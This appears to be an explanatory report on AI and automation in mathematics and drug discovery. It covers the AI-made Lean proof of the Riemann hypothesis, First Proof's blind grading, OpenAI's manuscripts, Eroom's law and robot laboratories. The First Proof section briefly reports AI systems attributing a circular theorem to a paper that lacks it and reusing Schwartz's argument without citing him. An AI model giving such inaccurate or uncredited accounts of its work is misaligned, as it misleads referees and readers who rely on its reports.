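On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given size can differ from a standard estimate. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. There was no paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a referee almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

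The Lean community checked the proof in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, whose wording experts had vetted long before. Several checkers, including Lean's own kernel and con-leche, then accepted an exported copy of the proof.

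On the same day another mathematician, Ravi Vakil, posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI, and an expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Torres notes, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the strongest case here for Lean having made a discovery possible. A single wrong lemma could bring down the 250,000-page argument, and no human team could have ruled out such an error. Autoformalization lets a system test each part before building on it, though it is less clear how much Alpöge and Claude relied on this during the search. By Alpöge's account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the ideas came from his months of work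 with Claude. He steered the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but not why. The proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract its ideas.

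## Choosing and judging problems in mathematics

Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's work. Someone also has to pose conjectures, choose definitions, make sure that each formal statement has its intended meaning, and explain proofs so that others can use them. Programs began posing conjectures in the 1970s, when they could still prove very little.

### Programs that pose conjectures

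In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, finished AM, a program that searched for interesting concepts and conjectures but couldn't prove anything. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb for creating new concepts and rating them. One rule was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had a way to list a number's divisors, this rule led it to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. It later produced the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which Christian Goldbach had proposed in 1742.

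After that, AM found little of interest. Lenat later attributed its early success partly to Lisp, the programming language it used. AM stored concepts as short Lisp programs, and a small change to such a program often gives another meaningful concept in elementary arithmetic but seldom does in more advanced mathematics.

Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz began developing at the University of Houston in the mid-1980s, worked on graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. It calculated many quantities for a collection of stored graphs and proposed inequalities between them. One such inequality was that in any connected graph,

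average distance between two points ≤ size of the largest set of points with no two joined.

For four points in a row, the average distance is 10/6, or about 1.67, and the largest such set has two points, so the inequality holds. Graffiti dropped any conjecture that failed for a stored graph. Most of the rest were true but dull, so Fajtlowicz also required each new conjecture to give a tighter limit than all the earlier ones for at least one stored graph. He circulated the conjectures that passed among mathematicians, and in 1988 Fan Chung proved the one about average distance.

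Both programs thus automated proposing conjectures, and Graffiti also automated part of the checking. People still decided which conjectures deserved a proof.

Google's AlphaEvolve, a much more powerful guess-and-check system, left even more of the choice to people. In November 2025 a team that included Terence Tao reported trying it on 67 problems. The mathematicians had picked all the problems and decided how to score the answers. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on most problems and beat it on several. Sometimes it also turned a pattern in a few cases into a general formula, in effect posing a conjecture.

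People also supplied the questions behind the famous AI results of 2026. In *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026), Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, says he works on a problem as part of a broader program, whereas "these models don't have broader agendas". *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) cites research which found that when language models do suggest research ideas, the ideas cover a narrower range than human papers and tend to connect existing topics.

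Automatic checking can also influence which questions people choose. Epoch AI's benchmark of open problems includes only problems whose answers a program can verify. Professional mathematicians propose the problems and rate how notable a solution would be. *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that the verification requirement biases the selection toward problems whose solution is a concrete object or algorithm and leaves out many important questions.

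### First Proof's second batch

The most careful test of AI on research mathematics in 2026 also used problems supplied by people. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own work but not published. Each had a proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first gave their problems to several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and no model solved any of them.

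The organizers then ran four AI systems themselves, giving them up to 24 hours and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others came from three academic teams and were harnesses, which are programs that call a language model many times and combine or check its answers. Thirty specialists reviewed the 39 solutions, at least two per solution, without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

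| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich, Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Together, the systems passed seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil did best with six, and it would probably have solved another if a technical fault had not kept it from answering. Faults also disrupted Momus's run. Moonshot cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT alone and passed the same number of problems.

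The referees found one solution, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, both correct and novel. It took a different route from the human proof and established a slightly stronger intermediate result. At the other extreme, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper that does not contain it.

Many solutions covered routine steps in great detail and hurried through the hard ones. Some also failed to credit earlier work. One problem was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had settled a few years earlier. Three systems solved it by adapting his argument. Two of them never cited his paper, although they reused even its labels. The solutions still passed because the organizers had told referees not to rate a correct solution below "minor revisions" for poor citations.

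These scores were out of date four months later, when OpenAI announced hundreds of new results from a stronger model. The test also covered only proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues write that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important, but that they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it.

### Definitions and theories

Two of the First Proof problems show how a definition can matter more than the proof that follows. In one, Sucharit Sarkar and his collaborators had invented a shape built from the ways of pairing up letters in a word, and asked whether it could always shrink to a point. Sarkar considered the definition the new part. Its properties were fairly easy to work out once someone understood it, and his team had found a counterexample in a few hours. All four systems also found one, including Momus, which didn't pass any other problem.

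The other problem was to find something natural that a given family of numbers counts. Three systems found different correct answers, and the referees thought each was slightly contrived. A proof assistant would accept all three, because "natural" isn't part of the formal problem.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the former research mathematician David Bessis describes the same division in his own work. He recalls a theorem that took only a few pages to prove once he had the right framework. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He later used one of those definitions to solve a well-known conjecture, and other mathematicians developed the framework further in a 700-page book.

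François Charton, who works on AI at the startup Axiom Math, said in May that theory building was "completely out of reach right now" for machines. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) explains that such work is hard to judge because a framework can be recognised as good only after it has turned up repeatedly in other people's work, which can take decades. A model therefore has much less to learn from than it does when Lean checks whether a proof is correct.

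### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made some progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

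The figure of 4,000 matters because readers can learn little about a system's ability from a list of successes without knowing the number of attempts. Collas had made this complaint about ten solutions that OpenAI published in August.

Mathematicians had posed the problems over many decades, and OpenAI had chosen which ones to give to the model. The release shows that a machine can work through a long list of questions posed by people, but it is not evidence that the machine would have thought of them.

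About 45% of the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released came with Lean code. OpenAI warned that results without it might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that one had a sign error that invalidated its argument and that the other two relied on the same construction. These withdrawals reflect only the errors found within a day, so they may understate how many of the manuscripts contain errors.

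Careful reading takes much longer. First Proof brought its 30 referees together for two days to assess 39 solutions of at most 12 pages, which is about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, the 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days of expert time. The manuscripts may also be harder to read. Seven specialists in formal mathematics found "astonishing and important mathematics" in the release but called most of the written versions impenetrable (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*).

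### Does the formal statement match?

Lean code removes the need to check every step of a proof, but someone still has to check what the code proves. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c, and states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Here are three attempts to state it in Lean, where ℕ stands for the whole numbers from 0 up:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
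∀ a b c n : ℕ, a < 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The first, an example from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. The second has one wrong symbol and is much more dangerous. No number in ℕ is below 0, so the statement is true only because no numbers meet its conditions, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it. The third states Fermat's theorem correctly.

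A mathematician who knows Lean can spot such errors in a short statement. But many modern theorems use concepts that mathlib doesn't define yet. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of new code. Axiom Math's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Kevin Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the definitions of all the unusual groups. He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

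The reasoning is that if Axiom had defined one of those groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a definition that was too broad could make the theorem easier to prove. Programmers can look for such errors by proving known facts about a new definition in Lean, such as that a group has the right number of elements. This problem did not arise for the Riemann hypothesis because its statement was already in mathlib.

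Code can also prove less than the paper it comes with. Xena counts about 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code (13%) where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, in full generality, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. In early December, the company disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the overall form of a four-dimensional sphere but isn't equivalent to it in the sense that calculus requires. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, while the six accompanying papers also claim that there are infinitely many.

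Matching statements is probably the easiest of the four tasks to automate further. Software can already confirm that code proves a statement from a trusted library, and mathematicians need to vet each new definition only once. For now, a fairly small group of people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics do the vetting.

### Explaining a proof

Avigad and colleagues argue that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. In February the company Math Inc. formalized a theorem about packing spheres in higher dimensions that a group of mathematicians was already working on. The group found the company's code harder to clean up than to replace, so it wrote its own version, also with help from AI. Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, so the code would have been useful mainly for helping people do more mathematics.

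Formal proofs can be hard to follow because of their length. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took up 18 pages in prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version also had to derive a deep earlier result. Charton expects software to translate proofs both into Lean and back into sketches that a mathematician can follow.

AI's explanations can already be good, but they aren't always. A First Proof referee rated the exposition in one of ChatGPT's solutions slightly above that of a typical human solution. Reviewers of another solution found the mathematics correct but "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". None of the geometry and topology solutions that needed a diagram included one. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases and plans to pay for workshops where mathematicians study major AI results.

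Avigad and colleagues single out two examples of AI work that added to understanding: Anthropic's result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and the unit distance proof, whose method other mathematicians soon reused.

### The early-career survey

The work of reading, explaining and choosing problems will fall largely to mathematicians now early in their careers. Three graduate students at MIT surveyed this group, and *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Woodruff, 2026) presents the 268 responses they received from graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions.

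In the MIT mathematics department survey described in DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), nearly 70% of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. More than three quarters said the speed of AI progress was reducing their motivation for research. Of those who used AI in their research, more than half disliked using it, yet over 60% paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT plan, mostly from fear of falling behind.

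The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. It also measures intentions, which may not predict how many will leave. On the other hand, people answered it before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If even a fraction of the 70% do leave, mathematics will have fewer people to judge a growing number of machine results.

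### Can taste and understanding be automated?

William Thurston, a 1982 Fields medalist, wrote that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis adds that mathematicians used to reward theorems because solving a famous conjecture was good evidence that someone had found a new concept. AI weakens that link by proving theorems without leaving behind a concept that people can use. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of First Proof's organizers, told Johnson that mathematicians don't just pull conjectures out of a box. She pointed out that a geologist could ask for the average color of a rock on Earth, but that it probably isn't an interesting question.

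Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, takes the opposite view. In a speech that Bessis quotes, he compared mathematics to chess and Go, which are closed systems with rules, and predicted that AI would be much better at it than people within about ten years. His prediction now looks too cautious for proofs. But the comparison fails for choosing problems, because the rules of logic don't determine which theorems matter in the way that the rules of chess determine who has won.

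Hinton's side has a better argument, and Collas accepts part of it. He wrote in August that no system yet chose which definitions were worth making, but that nothing known prevents one from doing so. Experts have also been poor at predicting what AI can't do. DeepTech notes that a month before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Tao had estimated that people and AI would settle it together around 2050.

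Collas's remaining objection is that someone must still recognize a good definition. A model trained to rank definitions would learn to satisfy a proxy, whereas a definition's real value depends on what people later build with it. This difficulty is serious but may be temporary. Mathematicians have left a long record of which definitions caught on, and AI agents could try building on a new one in days instead of decades. Peter Scholze, another Fields medalist, whom Bessis also quotes, thinks mathematicians find the right definitions by working on the right problems. If so, a machine that works on thousands of problems may also get better at finding the right definitions.

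Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) holds that mathematics is by definition a human practice, and Collas uses "understanding" to mean human understanding. Under these definitions, no evidence could show that a machine had taken over mathematics, though a machine could still help people understand it.

The rest can be tested, though not by counting solved problems. The best evidence that taste can be automated would be a definition or conjecture that an AI system chose without prompting and that mathematicians in several fields then kept using in their own work. A quicker test would be to have experts rank research questions from people and machines without knowing which were which, although the experts might disagree as much as the alignment researchers in the TASTE study did. To test explanation, two groups of students could study the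 same proof, one using a machine's explanation and the other an expert's, and then try to prove a variation of the theorem.

The view that taste is different would gain support if AI kept proving harder theorems for years while people still came up with nearly all the concepts that mathematicians adopted. The record up to December 2026 fits that view, but machines had been proving major theorems for less than a year by then, which is too short for most new definitions to catch on, whoever makes them.

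## High-throughput screening in drug discovery

*High-throughput screening* uses robots to quickly test large collections of compounds for one particular effect, such as blocking a protein. Most compounds that pass such a test never become medicines, whereas a proof that Lean accepts is almost certainly correct. Drug companies expanded their use of screening from the late 1980s in the hope of finding more drugs, but the research cost of each new drug kept rising.

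### How a screen works

*Principles of early drug discovery* (Hughes, Rees and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual steps. The HIV drug maraviroc, which began as a screening hit at Pfizer, illustrates some of them.

1. Choose a target, usually a protein that matters in the disease. For maraviroc this was CCR5, a protein on immune cells that many strains of HIV use to get inside.
2. Validate the target by finding evidence that changing its activity would help, for example in mice bred without it. The evidence for CCR5 was unusually good, because people who inherit two defective copies of its gene are highly resistant to HIV.
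3. Build an *assay*, a test that turns a compound's effect into a signal a machine can read. One common design puts a radioactive or fluorescent label on a molecule that normally binds to the target. If a compound takes that molecule's place, the signal changes. Other assays measure how living cells respond.
4. Prepare the library, the company's collection of compounds. Large companies have between half a million and four million.
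5. Let robots run the assay on plastic plates with 384 or 1,536 small wells, each holding as little as a few microliters.
6. Test the active compounds again. Hughes and colleagues count a compound as a hit only if its activity shows up the second time.
7. Turn hits into leads. Chemists make variants that are more potent, more selective and easier for the body to absorb, then test them in cells and animals. The best one goes on to human trials.

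Robots took over steps 5 and 6 and the handling of the library. People still chose the targets, designed the assays and reworked the hits. Hook (1996) noted in *Team building and leadership in the successful implementation of automation* that chemists often alter a screening lead "beyond recognition" when developing it into a drug.

Screeners check the assay itself with control wells, some showing the full effect and some showing none. The usual measure of quality is

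Z′ = 1 − 3(σ₁ + σ₂) / |μ₁ − μ₂|

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average signals from the two kinds of control and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. With averages of 100 and 10 and standard deviations of 5 and 4, Z′ is 0.7, which is good. But Z′ only measures how cleanly and consistently the assay separates its controls. An assay can have an excellent Z′ even if blocking its target does nothing for patients.

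### From 800 a week to 100,000 a day

Before automation, chemists weighed and diluted each compound by hand, and a company screened about 20,000 a year, according to the review *High-throughput screening of nanoparticles in drug delivery*. Pfizer started screening synthetic compounds on 96-well plates in 1986. *Origin and evolution of high throughput screening* (2007) reports that Pfizer screened 800 compounds a week at first and 7,200 a week by 1989.

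By 1996, Hook had reported a method that could process more than 30,000 samples a day. Two years later, in *Abstracts of papers presented at the ISLAR*, the supplier PE Tropix still described rates above 100,000 a day as an emerging technology. In *The changing role of automation in High Throughput Screening*, Schopfer (2009) puts the capacity of the largest facilities at 100,000 wells a day. That is about 70 times Pfizer's rate in 1989, though the comparison is rough because a compound can take up several wells. The review *Microfluidic Devices for Drug Assays* later gave a similar figure, so growth seems to have slowed. Facilities also had less reason to go faster, since one with that capacity can screen two million compounds in about three weeks.

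During the 1980s and 1990s, combinatorial chemistry, which builds many molecules in parallel from a set of interchangeable parts, also multiplied the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800.

By 1992 screening supplied the starting compounds for about 40% of Pfizer's discovery projects. Faster screening also put pressure on the next step, and in 1995 Pfizer began to automate tests of how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes a compound and whether it is toxic. By 1999 the tests of absorption and breakdown were a full part of its discovery cycle. So automation spread from one step to the next, but mostly from one kind of test to another. Hook predicted in 1996 that a company that seized the opportunity would have "overflowing drug pipelines into the next century".

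### Eroom's law

The pipelines did not overflow. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved per billion dollars of industry research, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold. Jack Scannell and three co-authors named this trend *Eroom's law* in 2012. Eroom is "Moore" backward, after Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve exponentially. The number halved roughly every nine years, and sixty years of that gives

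2^(60/9) ≈ 100.

Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that drug approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, while spending per drug grew. Approvals are a crude measure of output, since a Covid vaccine that let billions of people return to normal life counts the same as a drug that is marginally better than the last one.

Scannell puts most weight on the success of earlier drugs. When a drug's patent expires, its price often drops by around 90%, and it works as well as before. A new pill for high blood pressure then has to compete with very good pills that cost almost nothing. Scannell and his coauthors called this the "better than the Beatles" problem in their 2012 paper, because new songs would be hard to sell if everyone could get the Beatles' whole catalog for free. Generic drugs filled about a third of US prescriptions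 in 1994 and now fill over 90%. Companies have therefore moved toward diseases where earlier research failed, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

Companies also gave up methods that had worked. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tried new compounds on patients with a freedom that would horrify people today, and Scannell thinks this may have been extremely productive. The 2012 paper also blamed more cautious regulators, companies' habit of adding staff and money, and too much faith in screening huge numbers of compounds against single molecules.

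The decline stopped around 2010. Annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, but new drugs tend to have fewer eligible patients, partly because companies work more on rare diseases. The recovery is small compared with the earlier fall. Scannell and Singh (2025), in *The predictive validity crisis*, estimate that the cost per approved drug is still 100 times its 1950 level.

### A better test or a bigger screen

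Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, offer an explanation for why much faster testing has not produced more drugs for the money. Their explanation is based on *predictive validity*, the correlation between a test's score and the outcome that matters. An assay with a correlation of 1 would rank compounds exactly by their benefit to patients, while with a correlation of 0, choosing by score would be no better than choosing at random.

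A simple version of the argument needs only one formula. Suppose a company tests N candidates and picks the one with the best score. Measure both scores and true quality in standard deviations from the average, and assume both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with correlation r. A candidate with score s then has an expected true quality of r × s, because only part of a high score reflects real merit. The expected quality of the winner is therefore

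r × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws).

The expected maximum is 3.24 for 1,000 draws, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.38 for 100,000. It grows slowly because extreme values are so rare.

| Predictive validity (r) | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.47 | 3.94 |

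At r = 0.5, going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 raises the winner's expected quality from 1.62 to 1.93. With 1,000 candidates, improving the test to r = 0.5 × 3.85/3.24, or about 0.59, would achieve the same gain. Raising validity by 0.1 therefore helps slightly more than running ten times as many tests. Screening does worst in the top row, where the test is so poor that even a hundredfold increase in candidates achieves almost nothing.

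By this measure, though, 0.1 isn't worth a hundredfold increase, which would take a rise to about 0.68. Scannell and Bosley's stronger claim depends on a different measure, the share of selected candidates that turn out to be successes. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 would succeed in patients, and the screen accepts only the top-scoring millionth. Their model then gives the following:

| Change | Share of selected candidates that succeed |
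| --- | --- |
| Starting point, r = 0.5 | 2.0% |
| Ten times as many candidates | 3.5% |
| A hundred times as many candidates | 5.7% |
| Same number of candidates, r = 0.6 | 5.4% |

Here the small improvement in validity helps much more than a tenfold increase in throughput and almost as much as a hundredfold one. But if the screen accepted the top thousandth instead, with successes equally rare, testing ten times as many candidates would help more than the extra 0.1 in validity. Scannell and Bosley claim only that validity matters more than throughput over much of the range they examined.

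They also looked at tests run in sequence. In one example, a tenth of candidates are good enough and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a validity of 0.9 finds one success for every 14 candidates screened, while two tests at 0.7 need 33 candidates per success and three at 0.6 need 70. A higher share of the candidates that pass the single test are also real successes. Adding a test can lower that share if its results closely match an earlier test's but barely correlate with the outcome in patients. Agreement between two laboratory tests is therefore weak evidence that either predicts that outcome well.

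### What the model assumes

*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, states most of its assumptions plainly. There are very many drug candidates, and fewer than about 10% would work in people, so the results fit early research better than late clinical trials. Various methods can estimate a candidate's value before human trials, and their estimates differ in how well they correlate with that value and with one another. Researchers advance the candidates that score above a threshold.

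The main calculations also assume normal distributions. Scannell and Bosley repeated them with other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results. The normal model also implies that the same correlation holds among the very best scores as among ordinary ones, which matters in a large screen. But if compounds tend to get the very highest scores because they interfere with the assay, more testing will mostly find more of those compounds.

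The hardest problem is that companies usually can't measure r. They test only a tiny fraction of candidates in people, and they never learn which of the rejected ones would have worked. Even if they knew the outcome for every candidate, they would need hundreds of candidates to confidently distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7. Scannell and colleagues estimate that this difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters human trials. Managers can easily count the compounds tested each month, but they can only make an educated guess about the assay's validity.

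This also makes it hard to test Scannell and Bosley's explanation of Eroom's law. They suggest that the average validity of the models in use has declined because companies stopped using the best ones once they had led to good drugs. Good laboratory models of stomach acid, for example, led to safe and effective drugs. Once those drugs became cheap generics, companies had little reason to use the models again. Poor models of other diseases stayed in use because no one had cured those diseases. The explanation is plausible, but no one has a record of average predictive validity since 1950.

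### Antibiotics, cancer and hepatitis C

The best support comes from particular diseases. Around 1930, researchers looking for antibacterial drugs tested a few hundred compounds in infected animals. According to Scannell and colleagues, this was more productive than screening about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets in the late 1990s and early 2000s. A test on an isolated protein can't show whether a compound will get into a living bacterium, but a test in an infected mouse can, along with much else. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the later researchers had to find drugs that the earlier ones had missed.

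Cancer research had a similar problem because laboratories spent decades screening compounds on fast-growing cancer cells. The resulting drugs worked well in a few cancers that also grow fast, including childhood leukemias, but had limited use in most others. Some blood cancers double in mass every one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. Researchers had known since the 1960s that doubling time predicts how patients respond to such drugs.

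Drugs for hepatitis C followed the development of a better test. The virus was very hard to grow in the laboratory, and developing drugs that attack it directly was impractical until researchers made *replicons*, pieces of its genetic material that copy themselves inside cultured cells. Bristol-Myers Squibb then used replicons in a large screen and found the starting point for the drug daclatasvir. High throughput was valuable there because the test was good, as the model predicts.

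### The dispute over screening

Schopfer, who ran biochemical screening at Novartis, described critics' view that companies had replaced "scientists' ingenuity with mindless screening" and that research productivity had fallen as a result. He agreed that the big automated systems had become inflexible, but argued that automation only lets scientists run experiments faster and with less variation. Whether the data are relevant still depends on the hypothesis and the design of the experiment.

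He also co-wrote the best-known defense of screening, *Impact of high-throughput screening in biomedical research* (Macarron, Banks and colleagues, 2011). He and his co-authors reject the charges that screening stifled creativity and contributed to the industry's decline. They describe it as one tool among several, and essential for finding new types of chemical structure. They also cite its wide adoption in companies and universities as a sign of its value. That argument is weak, since poor disease models have also been widely used for decades.

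The drugs are better evidence. Besides maraviroc and daclatasvir, screening hits led to sitagliptin for type 2 diabetes, sorafenib for kidney and liver cancer, and eltrombopag, which raises the number of platelets in the blood. According to *High-throughput screening of nanoparticles in drug delivery*, of the 58 drugs approved between 1991 and 2008 with a known starting compound, 19 came from screening. This may understate screening's contribution, because a drug takes 12 to 15 years to develop and many of those approved in the 1990s were already in development before large screens existed. But we can't tell from this figure how many of the 19 drugs chemists would have found by other means, or what else the companies could have done with the money.

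Companies tested far more compounds in 2009 than in 1989, but over those years they got fewer new drugs for each dollar of research, so screening failed to stop the decline.

This evidence doesn't show that screening caused the decline in efficiency. Efficiency had been falling for about forty years before screening became widespread. At a steady halving every nine years, it would have dropped about 22-fold by 1990 and only another 4.7-fold by 2010. Cheap generics and stricter rules were pushing costs up throughout, so the later fall might have been worse without screening. It might also have been milder if companies had spent their screening budgets on better disease models. The antibacterial case suggests that screening did harm where it displaced a more valid test, but one field is too little evidence to judge its effect on the whole industry.

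The recovery since 2010 doesn't settle it either. Defenders of screening had told the trade journalist McGee that the investments were only just maturing and would have more effect over the next several years, and approvals did later rise. Scannell credits genetics instead. For rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, researchers can match the laboratory model to patients with that exact fault, which raises the model's predictive validity. The shift toward rare diseases fits Scannell's explanation better, although screening may have supplied some of the compounds.

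Companies don't invest more in validity, Scannell argues, because they can patent a new compound but can't keep most of the benefit of a better disease model. Once the model has led to a successful early trial, competitors can pursue the same mechanism without having paid for the model. In 2018 about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, chosen with the help of cell and animal tests that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

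## Machine-designed molecules and robot laboratories

In a high-throughput screen, robots test the compounds that people load, in the order that people set. By the late 2000s, a few laboratory robots were also choosing their next experiments. The first drugs designed by software did not reach patients until the 2020s.

### Adam and Eve

Ross King and colleagues in Britain built Adam, which they called a robot scientist, to fill a gap in what biologists knew about yeast. Yeast carries out certain chemical reactions, so it must have the enzymes for them, but nobody knew which genes encoded some of these enzymes. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (2010) describes how Adam looked for candidates. The whole loop ran roughly as follows:

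1. Take an enzyme with no known gene.
2. Find genes that encode the same enzyme in other species, then search for yeast genes with a similar sequence. Each match is a hypothesis.
3. Use a logical model of yeast metabolism to predict how a strain without that gene would grow on particular nutrients.
4. Take the strain from the freezer, grow it and measure the growth.
5. Compare the result with the prediction and choose the next experiment.

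Adam could start about 1,000 experiments and make over 200,000 observations a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* explains that the software picked experiments to keep down the total cost of identifying the genes, while people only maintained the equipment and refilled supplies.

By 2009 Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 that had no earlier evidence. Growth is only indirect evidence of what a gene does, so the researchers purified the proteins from three of the genes and tested them by hand, with results that agreed with Adam's.

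People supplied the metabolic model, databases, search programs and yeast strains beforehand. Every hypothesis had the form "this gene encodes this enzyme". Adam chose well among these hypotheses, but it had no way to assess whether a different question about yeast was more interesting.

King's next robot, Eve, worked on drugs for tropical diseases. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (2015) describes how Eve combined screening with a model that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure. Eve screened part of a library, retested the hits, fitted the model to the results and used it to choose which compounds to test next.

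Suppose a library of 10,000 compounds contains 50 active ones. Testing 2,000 at random finds about 10. If the model then picks compounds that are active three times as often as randomly chosen ones, another 2,000 tests find about 30 more. Together, the two rounds find about 40 of the 50 active compounds for less than half the cost of a full screen. Whether the saving is worth it depends on the value of the ten missed compounds. The claim that Eve beats standard screening rests on an economic model of this trade-off.

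Eve's assays used engineered yeast cells and could test for combinations of properties, such as blocking a parasite's enzyme without blocking the human version. Eve found that TNP-470, a compound developed against cancer, strongly inhibits an enzyme of a malaria parasite. *Automating the practice of science*, a 2025 review, ranks triclosan first among Eve's findings. Triclosan is an antimicrobial used in toothpaste that may also help against malaria. Chemists had made both compounds long before, so Eve hadn't designed a drug. Data from its own screens had allowed it to automate the choice of experiments.

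### The A-Lab and its X-ray check

The A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to make materials that existed only as predictions. To choose its targets, the team started from a database of computed crystals and removed those that appeared in certain collections of known materials, which left 432 (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*). Of these, 146 would be stable in air, and the team picked the ones whose ingredients were easy to get.

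For each target, software trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make it. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If less than half the product was the target, another program worked out which reactions had gone wrong and proposed ingredients that would avoid them. This stage improved the yield for nine targets, including six that the first recipes had not produced at all.

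The original A-Lab paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days. Within days of publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected publicly. A full critique he co-wrote, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

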